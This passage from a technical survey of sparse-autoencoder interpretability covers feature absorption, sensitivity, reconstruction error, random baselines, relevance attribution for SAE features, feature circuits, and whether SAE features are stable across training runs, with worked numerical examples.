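A feature can therefore have a single meaning in its activations but a mixed one in its decoder vector. Someone who looks only at the texts that activate the "short" feature will find nothing wrong with it. But if they measure how much the "starts with S" feature contributed when the model spelled "short", they will get zero.

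Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. They counted a case only when one feature had a much larger effect than any other, so they probably missed some. They measured absorption only for first letters, where every word belongs to exactly one broader category, so rates for other concepts may differ.

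They suggest that penalties designed for hierarchies might reduce absorption. In their artificial data, absorption left a mismatch between a feature's encoder and decoder, which might help researchers detect it and recover the hierarchy.

### Do features respond to new examples?

Absorption is one reason a feature may be inactive on inputs that seem to fit it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often this happens, whatever the cause. They showed a language model 15 texts that activated a feature and asked it to write ten similar ones. A feature's *sensitivity* is the share of these new texts that activate it. They did not use written descriptions of the features, because a feature might then fail to activate only because its description was too broad.

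In a Gemma Scope SAE with a million features, most of the tested features scored well. Of the 1,347 that were easy to interpret by the usual automated test, 82 (about 6%) responded to no more than half of the new texts, and 23 (about 2%) responded to no more than a fifth.

Poor imitation can't explain most of the new texts' failures to activate a feature. People compared texts with a feature's real examples without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the new texts that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from its examples, versus 83% of texts that had activated it.

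Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 features, but 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. Tian and colleagues found the same decline with width in seven types of SAE, including the Matryoshka type, which is meant to avoid problems that come with size. In Fereidouni and colleagues' study, however, wider SAEs separated concepts better. Both findings can be true, because a more specific feature can mix fewer meanings and still miss more of what its examples have in common.

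These averages exclude features that were too rare to provide 15 examples in 2 million tokens, and features that often stopped responding when the examples were shortened. This removed 79% of the features sampled from the million-feature SAEs. The results therefore apply to fairly common features that don't need much context, and we can't tell whether the others are more or less sensitive.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

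Even if every feature had one meaning and never missed an example, the SAE would explain only the part of the activation that it reconstructs. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tried to predict the remaining part, the reconstruction error, from the original activation with a linear formula.

When an SAE lacks a feature, its error is predictable in this way. In the earlier example of texture and tumour directions at right angles, the error of an SAE without a tumour feature is always exactly the tumour part, which a fixed matrix can calculate from the activation. A larger SAE could learn the missing feature and remove the error.

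Other errors don't follow a linear formula. The SAE with three features in two dimensions made no error when feature 1 or feature 2 occurred alone, but reconstructed only half of the activation when both occurred. A linear formula that gives zero for each feature alone must also give zero for their sum, so it can't predict this error.

Across SAEs for two Gemma 2 models, a linear formula predicted between 15% and 72% of the variation in their error. In the models' middle layers, widening the SAE reduced the linear part of the error but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged when the number of active features stayed the same. If this trend continues, wider SAEs alone won't remove the remaining error. In some other layers, the nonlinear part seemed to shrink somewhat.

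Engels and colleagues suspect that a larger SAE could learn fewer additional features from the nonlinear part of the error than from the linear part. To test this, they trained a new SAE on each part of the error from one layer. The SAEs left 59% of the variation unexplained in the nonlinear part and 54% in the linear part, and the features from the nonlinear part were about 5 percentage points harder to interpret. These differences fit their hypothesis but are small.

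The nonlinear part of the error still affects the model's predictions. Adding either part of the error back to the reconstruction improved those predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size. An explanation of the whole activation therefore needs a term for the error, and any meanings in that term remain mixed.

The researchers also tried to reduce the error by replacing the encoder with an algorithm that searches for a better combination of features for each input. This cut the total error by 3 to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part, so encoder mistakes like the one in the three-feature example probably explain little of the nonlinear error. They could predict up to about 10% of the total error from SAE features in earlier parts of the model. Engels and colleagues conclude that researchers can still improve SAEs, but should look beyond making them larger.

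### Would partly random SAEs do as well?

High interpretability or reconstruction scores are good evidence for SAEs only if an SAE that had learned less would score worse. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested this on artificial data. They generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct number of features and the correct sparsity.

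When all 3,200 features were equally common, a top-k SAE recovered 99.9% of them. A BatchTopK SAE found close matches for only 3, although it explained about 67% of the variation in the activations. In a more realistic version, where some features were far more common than others, the top-k SAE recovered 43%, and the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered 7 to 9%, mainly the most common ones. All four explained about 71% of the variation, so this measure did not reflect how many features each had found.

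For real language models, nobody has a list of the true features. Korznikov and colleagues therefore trained SAEs with one part held at or near its random starting values:

- With a *frozen decoder*, the decoder vectors stay random, so the SAE can't learn which directions to use.
- With a *frozen encoder*, the encoder directions stay random. Training can adjust each feature's threshold, but can't choose what kind of input activates it.
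- With a *soft-frozen decoder*, each decoder vector can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

These baselines test how much the scores depend on what the SAE has learned. They leave the language model intact, whereas Bricken and colleagues' check shuffled its weights.

The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. The probing test classifies texts using the single feature that best tracks a concept, such as positive sentiment. Guessing would score 0.5 on average. The editing test changes feature activations to alter one fact while preserving others. For example, the model should place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French.

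| SAE | Variation explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In an automated test of interpretability, the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90. Even with a frozen encoder, about 30% of features scored above 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the size of the SAE inflates the probing scores, because with more than 73,000 features, some feature will track almost any given concept by chance.

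No single baseline matched the trained SAE on every test. The soft-frozen decoder came closest overall, but its directions are only partly random. A vector made of 0.8 times a random direction and 0.6 times a true feature at right angles to it satisfies the 0.8 limit. Its cosine similarity with that feature is 0.6, compared with typically about 0.02 between two random directions in this layer. The baseline's encoder is also free to learn. Still, raising the limit to 0.95, which reduces the possible learned part from 0.6 to about 0.3, only lowered the probing score to 0.64 and the editing score to 0.68.

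Full training usually helped. The comparisons covered two models and several layers, with three training runs for each SAE. Trained SAEs explained significantly more variation than the baselines in all 30 comparisons, and were significantly better at probing in 21 and at editing in 20. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict against SAEs themselves.

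The same baselines could help interpret Fereidouni and colleagues' separability scores. An SAE with a frozen encoder can have as few active features per input as a trained one, so its score on the news stories would show how much of the increase from 0.37 to 0.71 comes from sparsity alone.

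## Can relevance be assigned to sparse-autoencoder features?

LRP can supply the relevance scores that an SAE lacks, because the SAE's decoder is a linear layer and LRP can pass relevance through any linear layer. The survey *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) likewise describes using an SAE to find components and then attribution to score them.

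### The same total, divided among different units

Suppose an output y depends linearly on a layer's activations x, so that y = w · x for some list of weights w. The relevance of neuron j is its contribution, wⱼxⱼ. If we replace x with the SAE's decomposition, x = Σ aᵢvᵢ + b + ε, the same output becomes

y = Σ aᵢ(w · vᵢ) + w · b + w · ε.

The relevance of SAE feature i is therefore aᵢ(w · vᵢ), its activation times the effect of its decoder vector on the output. The offset b and the reconstruction error ε also get relevance, so the scores add up to exactly y.

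In the layer with two neurons and three features at 120 degrees to one another, an output that measures feature 2 has w = v₂ = (−0.5, 0.87). When feature 2 occurs alone, the layer's activation is also (−0.5, 0.87).

| Unit | Activation | Effect on the output per unit of activation | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| Neuron 2 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| SAE feature 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

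The neurons' relevances add up to 1, and so do the features', because features 1 and 3 are off. But the neuron explanation uses two neurons that also respond to other features, while the feature explanation uses a single feature.

Most outputs are not linear in a layer's activations. For these, we can replace w with the list c from the subspace methods, which contains each neuron's relevance divided by its activation. Feature i then gets relevance aᵢ(vᵢ · c). This applies the basic LRP rule to the decoder, so a feature that supplied a third of a neuron's activation gets a third of that neuron's relevance. Many researchers use the gradient of the output instead of c, which makes the score the feature's activation times its gradient.

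Researchers calculate relevance scores for SAE features by inserting the SAE into the network and adding the reconstruction error back to its output, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes. This leaves the layer's activation unchanged, so the scores apply to the original prediction.

The total depends on using the encoder's activations. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, skip the encoder for simplicity and measure how far the layer's activation points along each decoder vector. In the example, these readings are −0.5, 1 and −0.5. Multiplying each by the effect of its decoder vector gives relevances of 0.25, 1 and 0.25, which add up to 1.5. Two absent features get credit because their directions overlap with that of feature 2. (Dupre la Tour and Mossing measure activations from their average instead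 of from zero, but overlapping directions cause the same double counting.)

This matters less for their purpose, which is to find features worth testing. They ranked features by how much more each contributed to an unwanted answer than to a good one, then tested the top 100 by strengthening or weakening each one. In two case studies, this method found more features that could change the model's behaviour than picking the 100 whose activations differed most between a misbehaving model and a well-behaved one.

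### Scoring features in CLIP

The group that developed CRP has applied this kind of scoring to SAE features. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) study CLIP, which turns images and texts into lists of numbers called embeddings. The model's output y for an image and a text is the cosine similarity of their embeddings. The researchers point out that CRP and similar methods typically score individual filters or neurons in convolutional networks, but that CLIP's transformer has no such interpretable units. They therefore trained top-k SAEs with 30,000 features, 64 of them active at a time, on the output of CLIP's last transformer block.

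The score of feature j is

Rⱼ = aⱼ · ∂y/∂aⱼ.

This estimates how much y would fall if the feature were set to zero, assuming that its effect stays proportional to its activation.

A common alternative, the Logit Lens, passes a feature's decoder vector alone through the model's final layers and compares the result, uⱼ, with the text embedding t. Each feature gets one score for each text, whatever the image. Dreyer and colleagues show how the two scores are related. If we neglect one bias term and write e for the image embedding, then

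Rⱼ = sⱼ [cos(uⱼ, t) − y · cos(uⱼ, e)].

The first term in the brackets is the Logit Lens score. When y is high, the second term lowers the score of a feature that already dominates the image embedding. The factor sⱼ grows with the feature's activation.

For example, suppose an image embedding consists of 3 units of a dog feature and 4 units of a grass feature. Suppose also that the two features are at right angles and that the embedding of the text "dog" points along the dog feature. If we leave out the normalisation in CLIP's final layers, the image embedding has length 5, so y is 3/5, or 0.6.

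| Feature | Logit Lens | Activation times gradient | Actual fall in y without the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0.38 | 0.6 |
| Grass | 0 | −0.38 | −0.4 |

The Logit Lens gives grass a score of zero, although grass pulls the embedding away from "dog" and removing it would raise y to 1. Activation times gradient captures this effect but underestimates the effect of removing the dog feature, because y doesn't change in proportion to that feature's activation.

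The gradient-based scores add up to 0, not to 0.6. Doubling every activation doesn't change the cosine similarity, so the positive and negative scores must cancel. The CLIP scores also add up to 0 if we include the SAE's offset and error and again neglect the bias term. We can use these scores to rank features and estimate the effect of removing them, but they don't divide up the output as LRP does.

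Dreyer and colleagues tested the ranking on 50 images from each of 100 ImageNet classes. They set the ten highest-ranked features to zero one at a time and measured the image's similarity to the class name. The score is the area under the resulting curve, so a lower score means that similarity fell faster. In one such test, activation times gradient scored 16.76, the Logit Lens scored 20.02, and a random order of the active features scored more than 25. In the reverse test, they started with every feature at zero and restored the highest-ranked ones first, so a higher score is better. They report that activation times gradient restored the output fastest, while the Logit Lens scored 29.22 and a random order scored 9.96.

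Much of the improvement over the Logit Lens in the first test seems to come from including the activation, since multiplying the Logit Lens score by the feature's activation worked about as well as using the gradient. This product often did worse than the gradient when features were restored, perhaps because the correction matters more when few features are present. Activation alone worked poorly. In the two largest models, some of the most active features seem to have contributed nothing or, like grass in the example, counted against the output.

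The scores also depend on the images used to calculate them. Every method that relied on average scores did much worse when the averages came from 500 random images instead of images of the class, and the Logit Lens then did best. We can therefore learn little about a class from average relevance unless it comes from images of that class.

Most of the SAE's features were hard to interpret, judging by how little their most activating images resembled each other. But the images looked more alike for features that activated more strongly on them (a correlation of 0.75). Strong activation also tends to raise a feature's relevance, so the features ranked most relevant should be easier to name than the average feature.

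In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) use the same scores in a tool for inspecting CLIP's predictions. Users can set a feature's activation anywhere from zero to twice its original value and run the model again. Labarta and colleagues included this step because a high score alone isn't enough to confirm that a feature caused a prediction.

### Circuits made of features and errors

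The CLIP scores cover one layer. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, score features throughout the language model Pythia-70M, using separate SAEs for the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of each layer. For grammar tasks they compare two inputs, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". The output m is the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". The score estimates how m would change if a feature's activation for the first input, aᵢ, were replaced by its activation for the second, a′ᵢ:

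score = (a′ᵢ − aᵢ) · ∂m/∂aᵢ.

Features with the same activation for both inputs get a score of zero, so the comparison leaves out most of what the two inputs share. With only one input, a′ᵢ is zero and the score is activation times gradient with the sign reversed. A single gradient underestimated the effects of features in the earliest layers, so Marks and colleagues averaged the gradients at ten points between the two activations, a method called integrated gradients.

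The circuit also includes the reconstruction error of each SAE at each token as a node, scored in the same way. These errors made up 1–15% of the variance in the activations. Including them means the circuit accounts for everything in the layer.

To test a circuit, the researchers keep the nodes whose scores exceed a threshold, set all others to their average values, and measure the share of the model's performance that remains, called the circuit's *faithfulness*. One task is to choose between "has" and "have" after "The secretaries near the cars". Across four such tasks, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half.

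Marks and colleagues say this comparison is unfair to neurons, because an error node is a list of numbers and a neuron is only one. When they removed the error nodes for the residual stream, even large circuits performed much worse. Removing the error nodes for the attention and MLP outputs did less damage. A circuit small enough for people to examine can also leave out most of the behaviour. An 86-node circuit for sentences like "The athlete that the managers like…" had a faithfulness of only 0.21.

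Kim, Kim and colleagues, in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), varied the units and the scoring rule separately in three image models. They used either residual-stream coordinates or SAE features as units, and scored each kind both with plain gradients and with a correction that removes or rescales noisy paths in the backward pass. The table shows how faithful the circuits were for a standard vision transformer, summarised over circuit sizes.

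| Units | Plain gradients | Corrected gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Residual-stream coordinates | 26.3% | 61.4% |
| SAE features | 74.2% | 94.1% |

Randomly chosen coordinates scored 24.9%, so with plain gradients, circuits of coordinates were hardly better than random. Much of the problem was the scoring rule, but SAE features did better under both rules. In the other two models, corrected gradients gave 42.8% for coordinates and 85.1% for features in DINOv2, and 32.4% and 82.3% in CLIP. Kim and colleagues also include error terms in their feature graphs, so part of the features' advantage may have the same cause as in the language model.

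### Removing a bias from a classifier

Marks and colleagues also used feature scores to change what a classifier relied on. They trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to distinguish professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could use gender as a clue. The researchers then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

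Their circuit for the classifier contained 67 features. The researchers looked at the texts that activated each feature and the words it made more likely, and judged 55 irrelevant to the task, including some that promote words associated with women. They set these 55 features to zero and, in one version, retrained the classifier on the original biased data. They call the method SHIFT.

| Classifier | Accuracy for profession | Accuracy for gender | Profession accuracy in the worst group |
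|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features removed using balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons removed using balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The second column shows how well the classifier's answers match gender, so 50% is ideal. After SHIFT and retraining, the classifier was almost as good as one trained on balanced data. Removing the features chosen by the researchers' judgement worked at least as well as removing the 55 features identified from labelled data as most responsible for the bias.

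"Sparse Feature Circuits" couldn't try SHIFT with neurons because almost none were interpretable. Instead, it used the balanced labels to choose 55 neurons to remove, which worked much less well. But in the grammar tasks, individual neurons had smaller effects than features, so 55 may be too few. A fairer comparison would have kept removing neurons until the gender accuracy stopped falling.

Marks and colleagues present SHIFT as a way to remove clues that nobody has identified in advance. But in this experiment they both chose the bias and judged the features, so it doesn't show how well people would do with a bias they didn't already know about.

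### What conservation means with an error term

With an SAE, conservation means that the features, offset and error together have the same total relevance as the layer's neurons. This holds for any SAE, however poor, because the error is whatever the reconstruction misses. If an SAE had an offset of zero and no active features, all the relevance would go to the error and the total would still be conserved. Conservation is therefore a check on the arithmetic, and the amount of relevance the error receives is a better sign of whether the features explain a prediction.

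That amount can be large even when the error is small. In the earlier example of an activation with a texture of strength 3 and a tumour of strength 0.5, an SAE that leaves out the tumour still captures 97% of the activation's squared length. But the output depends only on the tumour, so all of the relevance is assigned to the error.

The error can also get little relevance because missing contributions cancel each other out. Suppose features 1 and 2 are both present with strength 1 in the three-feature layer, and the output still measures feature 2's direction. As we saw earlier, the SAE gives both features an activation of 0.5, half the correct value.

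| | Contribution at the correct strength | Relevance using the SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| Feature 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Error | 0 | 0.25 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The error's relevance of 0.25 is the sum of the 0.5 missing from feature 2 and the −0.25 missing from feature 1. The total is correct, but each feature's score is half what it should be.

With top-k SAEs, a small change in a layer's activation can also move relevance between the features and the error. Suppose an SAE has one feature along each axis of a two-neuron layer and keeps only the more active feature (k = 1). The output is the sum of the two neurons. For the activation (1, 0.9), feature 1 has a relevance of 1 and the error has 0.9. If the activation changes to (0.85, 0.9), feature 1 switches off, feature 2 gets 0.9 and the error gets 0.85. The explanation now contains a different feature, although the output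 fell only from 1.9 to 1.75.

Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, found that such switches are common. In five pairs of public top-k SAEs on neighbouring layers of small language models, setting one feature to zero changed which features were active in the next layer in 74–89% of cases. Gradient-based scores miss features that switch on, because they hold the set of active features fixed. For one pair, the typical error in the predicted activations was 74% of the size of the actual change. Using the gradients to predict all the encoder's readings and then choosing the top k again reduced this error to 12%.

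But the better predictions of feature activations gave worse predictions of the model's output. Li inserted both sets of predicted activations into the model, keeping the reconstruction error from before the feature was removed, and measured the effect on the model's choice between two verb forms. The standard method missed the actual change by 0.146 on average and the improved method by 0.285. Predicting no change would have missed it by 0.237.

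This is because the reconstruction error also changes when features switch on or off. In the two-neuron example, the layer's activation moves by 0.15 but the SAE's reconstruction moves by 1.35, and a change in the error makes up the difference. In the real SAEs, the features that switched typically moved the reconstruction 1.25 to 1.72 times as far as the model's activation moved. Anyone who uses feature scores to predict an intervention's effect on later layers therefore also has to account for changes in the error.

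### Which parts of an image activate a feature?

CRP draws a heatmap for each channel by passing relevance back to the pixels, and the same can be done for SAE features. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) starts at a feature's activation and passes relevance back through the SAE's encoder and the layers below, using AttnLRP, a version of LRP with rules for attention. This corresponds to starting CRP's backward pass at a channel instead of a class.

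Researchers often interpret a feature by looking at the image patches where it is most active. This can mislead in a transformer, because attention moves information between patches, so something in one patch can activate a feature in another. Han and colleagues describe a CLIP feature they call "Despair". In one image, it is most active on a patch of floor in the background, but the backward pass points to spilled pills elsewhere. They report that the feature activates only when spilled pills and a frowning face appear together.

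The test of these maps started with a blank image and added patches of the original, beginning with those that the backward pass scored highest. This restored the feature's activation much faster than starting with the patches where the feature had been most active. AttnLRP also did better than integrated gradients, plain gradients and KernelSHAP, a method that estimates contributions by removing parts of the input. The backward pass helped slightly even for features that were active in the expected place. A mostly blank image is unlike the images CLIP normally processes, so the test shows that the chosen patches can activate the feature, but not necessarily that they did so in the original image.

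Han and colleagues also inspected the first 100 features in each layer and used their own judgement to count those that were active in a different place from the apparent cause of the activity. Such features were rare before layer 9 and made up about 14% in layer 22. In the early layers, all of them were active at the class token, which summarises the image and has no position of its own. A later account of the method, *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026), calls the evidence "attributional" instead of causal, which better describes what a backward pass provides.

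The two directions can be combined to show which parts of an input affected an output through a particular feature. *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability* (2026) proposes doing this for language models by scoring the SAE features for an output, then passing those scores back through the encoder to the input tokens. In CRP's terms, each feature would get its own conditional heatmap. These heatmaps would add up to the ordinary one only if the SAE's reconstruction error also had a heatmap, because the error also depends on the input and can carry part of the relevance.

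## When would neurons and sparse-autoencoder features be the same units?

Whether any neuron in a layer is the same unit as a feature of an SAE trained on that layer depends on what we mean by "the same". It also depends on which SAE we train, because the layer's neurons are fixed but two SAEs trained on it can learn different features.

### Four tests of sameness

We could call a neuron and an SAE feature the same unit if:

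- the feature's decoder vector points along the neuron's axis (for a vector of length 1, its cosine similarity with the axis is simply its entry for that neuron);
- their activations rise and fall together, with a correlation close to 1;
- the same inputs activate both most strongly;
- ablating either one changes the network's output by the same amount.

A neuron and a feature can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose the "starts with S" feature from the section on absorption pointed exactly along a neuron's axis. On the word "short", this feature is inactive, and another feature contributes the "starts with S" direction instead. The neuron is still active, so its activation differs from the feature's even though their directions match.

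A neuron's activation can also correlate perfectly with a feature's even when their directions differ greatly. Suppose a feature adds 0.1 times its activation to each of 100 neurons, and nothing else affects one of them. That neuron's activation is always a tenth of the feature's, so their correlation is 1, but the cosine between their directions is 0.1. If the output is the projection of the neurons' activations onto the feature's direction, ablating the neuron removes 1% of what ablating the feature removes.

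Comparing top examples is a weak test of whether two units are the same, because top examples leave out everything a unit does at lower activations. For example, a neuron might rise by 1 for fur, which is in 1% of images, and by 0.3 for grass, which is in 30%. Its most activating images would all show fur, just like those of a fur feature, but the activations of the two units would have a correlation of only 0.59.

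Ablating a neuron and ablating a feature may have the same effect only because the output doesn't depend on how they differ. If the output depends only on neuron 1, removing a feature that adds 1 to both neuron 1 and neuron 2 has the same effect as subtracting 1 from neuron 1 alone. The effects would differ for an output that also depended on neuron 2.

The tests often agree when both units are SAE features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared features from two SAEs trained on GPT-2. Among pairs with a decoder cosine above 0.5, the cosine accounted for 87% of the variation in how similar their activations were. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, 2026) reports that SAEs with more similar decoder vectors also get more similar automatic descriptions. We can't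 assume the same for neurons, which often carry small parts of many features.

### Three layers with two neurons

The table shows the results of the tests for three arrangements of features, assuming that the features are equally common and independent and that the SAE reads each one correctly. For the last column, the feature occurs alone with strength 1, and the output measures activity along the feature's direction. The column shows how much ablating the closest neuron lowers this output, compared with a drop of 1 from ablating the feature itself.

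| Arrangement | Feature | Closest neuron | Cosine | Correlation | Fall in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the axes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| On the axes | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rotated by 45° | Fur | Both equally | 0.71 and 0.71 | 0.71 and 0.71 | 0.5 |
| Rotated by 45° | Wheels | Both equally | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 | 0.5 |
| Three at 120° | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.82 | 1 |
| Three at 120° | 2 | 2 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
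| Three at 120° | 3 | 2 | −0.87 | −0.71 | 0.75 |

When the features lie on the axes, the SAE has nothing to add and the two lists are identical.

In the rotated layer, neither neuron matches a feature, even though there is no superposition. So a difference between an SAE's features and a layer's neurons is not evidence of superposition on its own. Neuron 1 would still pass the top-examples test for fur, because the images that activate it most show fur without wheels.

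Researchers often count two SAE features as the same if their cosine is at least 0.7. By that standard, the fur feature would match both neurons. A comparison with neurons needs a stricter threshold. A decoder vector's squared cosines with all the neuron axes add up to 1, so a cosine of 0.7 with one neuron leaves about half of the vector's squared length on other neurons.

In the layer with three features, feature 1 points exactly along neuron 1's axis. The correlation between the two is still only 0.82, because features 2 and 3 each push neuron 1 down to −0.5. Features 2 and 3 are both closest to neuron 2's axis, one in the positive direction and one in the negative, so the features and neurons can't be paired one to one.

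The exact match also depends on the arbitrary angle at which we drew the features. If we rotate all three by 15 degrees, their cosines with the closest axis become 0.97, 0.71 and −0.97. An SAE would find them equally well at either angle. In a layer without a privileged basis, such as the residual stream, the network would also work equally well with either.

A ReLU changes feature 2 from (−0.5, 0.87) to (0, 0.87) and feature 3 from (−0.5, −0.87) to (0, 0). If the features occur one at a time, neuron 1 now responds only to feature 1, neuron 2 responds only to feature 2, and neither responds to feature 3. An SAE trained on the activations before the ReLU could find three features, while one trained on the activations after it would find the two neurons.

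### Virtual neurons may have no direction

PURE splits a neuron into virtual neurons according to what drove it. These virtual neurons can fail to match any SAE feature for another reason. In the small network from the section on CRP, where h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = 2x₂ + x₃, an SAE can separate fur (x₁) from wheels (x₂) because h₂ also responds to wheels.

If h₂ were equal to x₃, fur and wheels would both change the channels by (1, 0). PURE could still split h₁ by using the layer below, but no direction in the channels' own layer would distinguish fur from wheels, so an SAE trained there could learn only one feature for both. To find a separate feature for fur, we would have to train the SAE on the layer below.

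### Do two SAEs learn the same features?

Before comparing SAE features with neurons, we should know whether training a second SAE would give the same features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two top-k SAEs on an MLP layer of the language model Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both and changed only the random seed that set the starting weights.

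Paulo and Belrose paired the features of the two SAEs to maximize average cosine similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each pairing. The SAEs shared 42% of their 32,768 features. Two SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared only 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of a typical SAE's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

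Many, but not all, unshared features were hard to interpret. One exception responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1 in an automated test. Its average cosine similarity with its partner in the other SAE was 0.10.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) reported a higher figure in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. Across 96 SAEs trained on GPT-2's residual stream, a feature reappeared in another SAE about 75% of the time on average. They compared only decoder vectors, which makes it easier for features to match, and their SAEs had half as many features. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between smaller SAEs, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

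The type of SAE matters too. In the table, "stable" features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and "unstable" ones in at most 5%.

| SAE | Active features per token | Variation explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3.4% |
| Top-k | 64 | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |

More training improved stability only up to a point, and about 8% of the top-k features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. These features mattered less, since removing them damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stability disappeared, but automatic descriptions of the features could still score well. Comparing features across seeds can therefore reveal a problem that interpretability scores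 miss.

An unstable feature may be one of several equally good ways to describe the same thing. Suppose a layer represents the days of the week as points around a circle. One SAE can reconstruct every point exactly with decoder vectors at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, using at most two active features per point. Another can do the same with vectors at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Yet no feature in one SAE has a cosine similarity above 0.5 with any feature in the other.

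Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence for this explanation. The individual unstable features differed between SAEs, but together they spanned much the same region of activation space. The researchers also trained SAEs on artificial data with 80 features in general positions and 20 confined to a single plane. The features in general positions reappeared in nearly every run, while those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that crowding features into a plane is enough to cause instability, but not that it causes all of the instability in real models.

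### Is there one correct list?

Leask and colleagues call a set of units *canonical* if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit can be divided further). They tested completeness and atomicity. Uniqueness was already in doubt because sparse autoencoders trained with different random seeds can learn different features.

One test of completeness inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Features without a close counterpart in the smaller SAE usually improved its reconstruction, so they contained information it lacked. Of the 1,536 features in one GPT-2 SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in an SAE half the size. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure". When it was active, the smaller SAE's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger SAE's rose only from 2.23 to 2.52.

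A larger SAE adds missing features, but it may also combine features. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. Six features are enough to describe any coloured shape, with two active at a time. An SAE with room for nine can learn one feature for each combination, such as "blue square" or "red circle". Only one feature is then active at a time, so the sparsity penalty favours the combinations.

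To see whether real features are combinations, they trained a second SAE, called a "meta-SAE", on the decoder vectors of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 features. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time.

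The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variation in the decoder vectors. The rest might include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists, in which case the parts don't fully describe the Einstein feature. The experiment shows that we can't assume an SAE feature is indivisible just because it has a clear description, though it doesn't show that GPT-2 itself uses the parts separately. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the size of an SAE to suit the task.

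### When SAEs would have to agree

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) ask when independent training runs are guaranteed to give nearly the same result. They call an SAE nearly *identifiable* if any two runs give almost the same decoder vectors and almost the same activations on each input, apart from the order and sign of the features.

Two SAEs can have the same decoder vectors and still represent the same activation with different features. Suppose both have features for "blue" along (1, 0), "square" along (0, 1) and "blue square" along (0.71, 0.71). For the activation (1, 1), one encoder could switch on "blue" and "square", each at 1, and the other could switch on only "blue square", at 1.41. Both reconstructions are exact, apart from rounding.

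Their main theorem guarantees agreement under four conditions:

- Both SAEs reconstruct almost every activation with a small error.
- The features active on any two inputs are, taken together, close enough to perpendicular. If z is any list of values for these features and D is the matrix of decoder vectors, ‖Dz‖² must lie between (1 − δ)‖z‖² and (1 + δ)‖z‖², where a small δ means nearly perpendicular features.
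- Features occur in varied combinations, so no two always occur together.
- The strengths of the active features also vary enough.

The "blue square" example breaks the second condition. If z is (1, 1, −1.41), the three decoder vectors cancel, so ‖Dz‖² is 0 although ‖z‖² is 4. The third condition excludes the earlier case where an SAE merges two features that always coincide.

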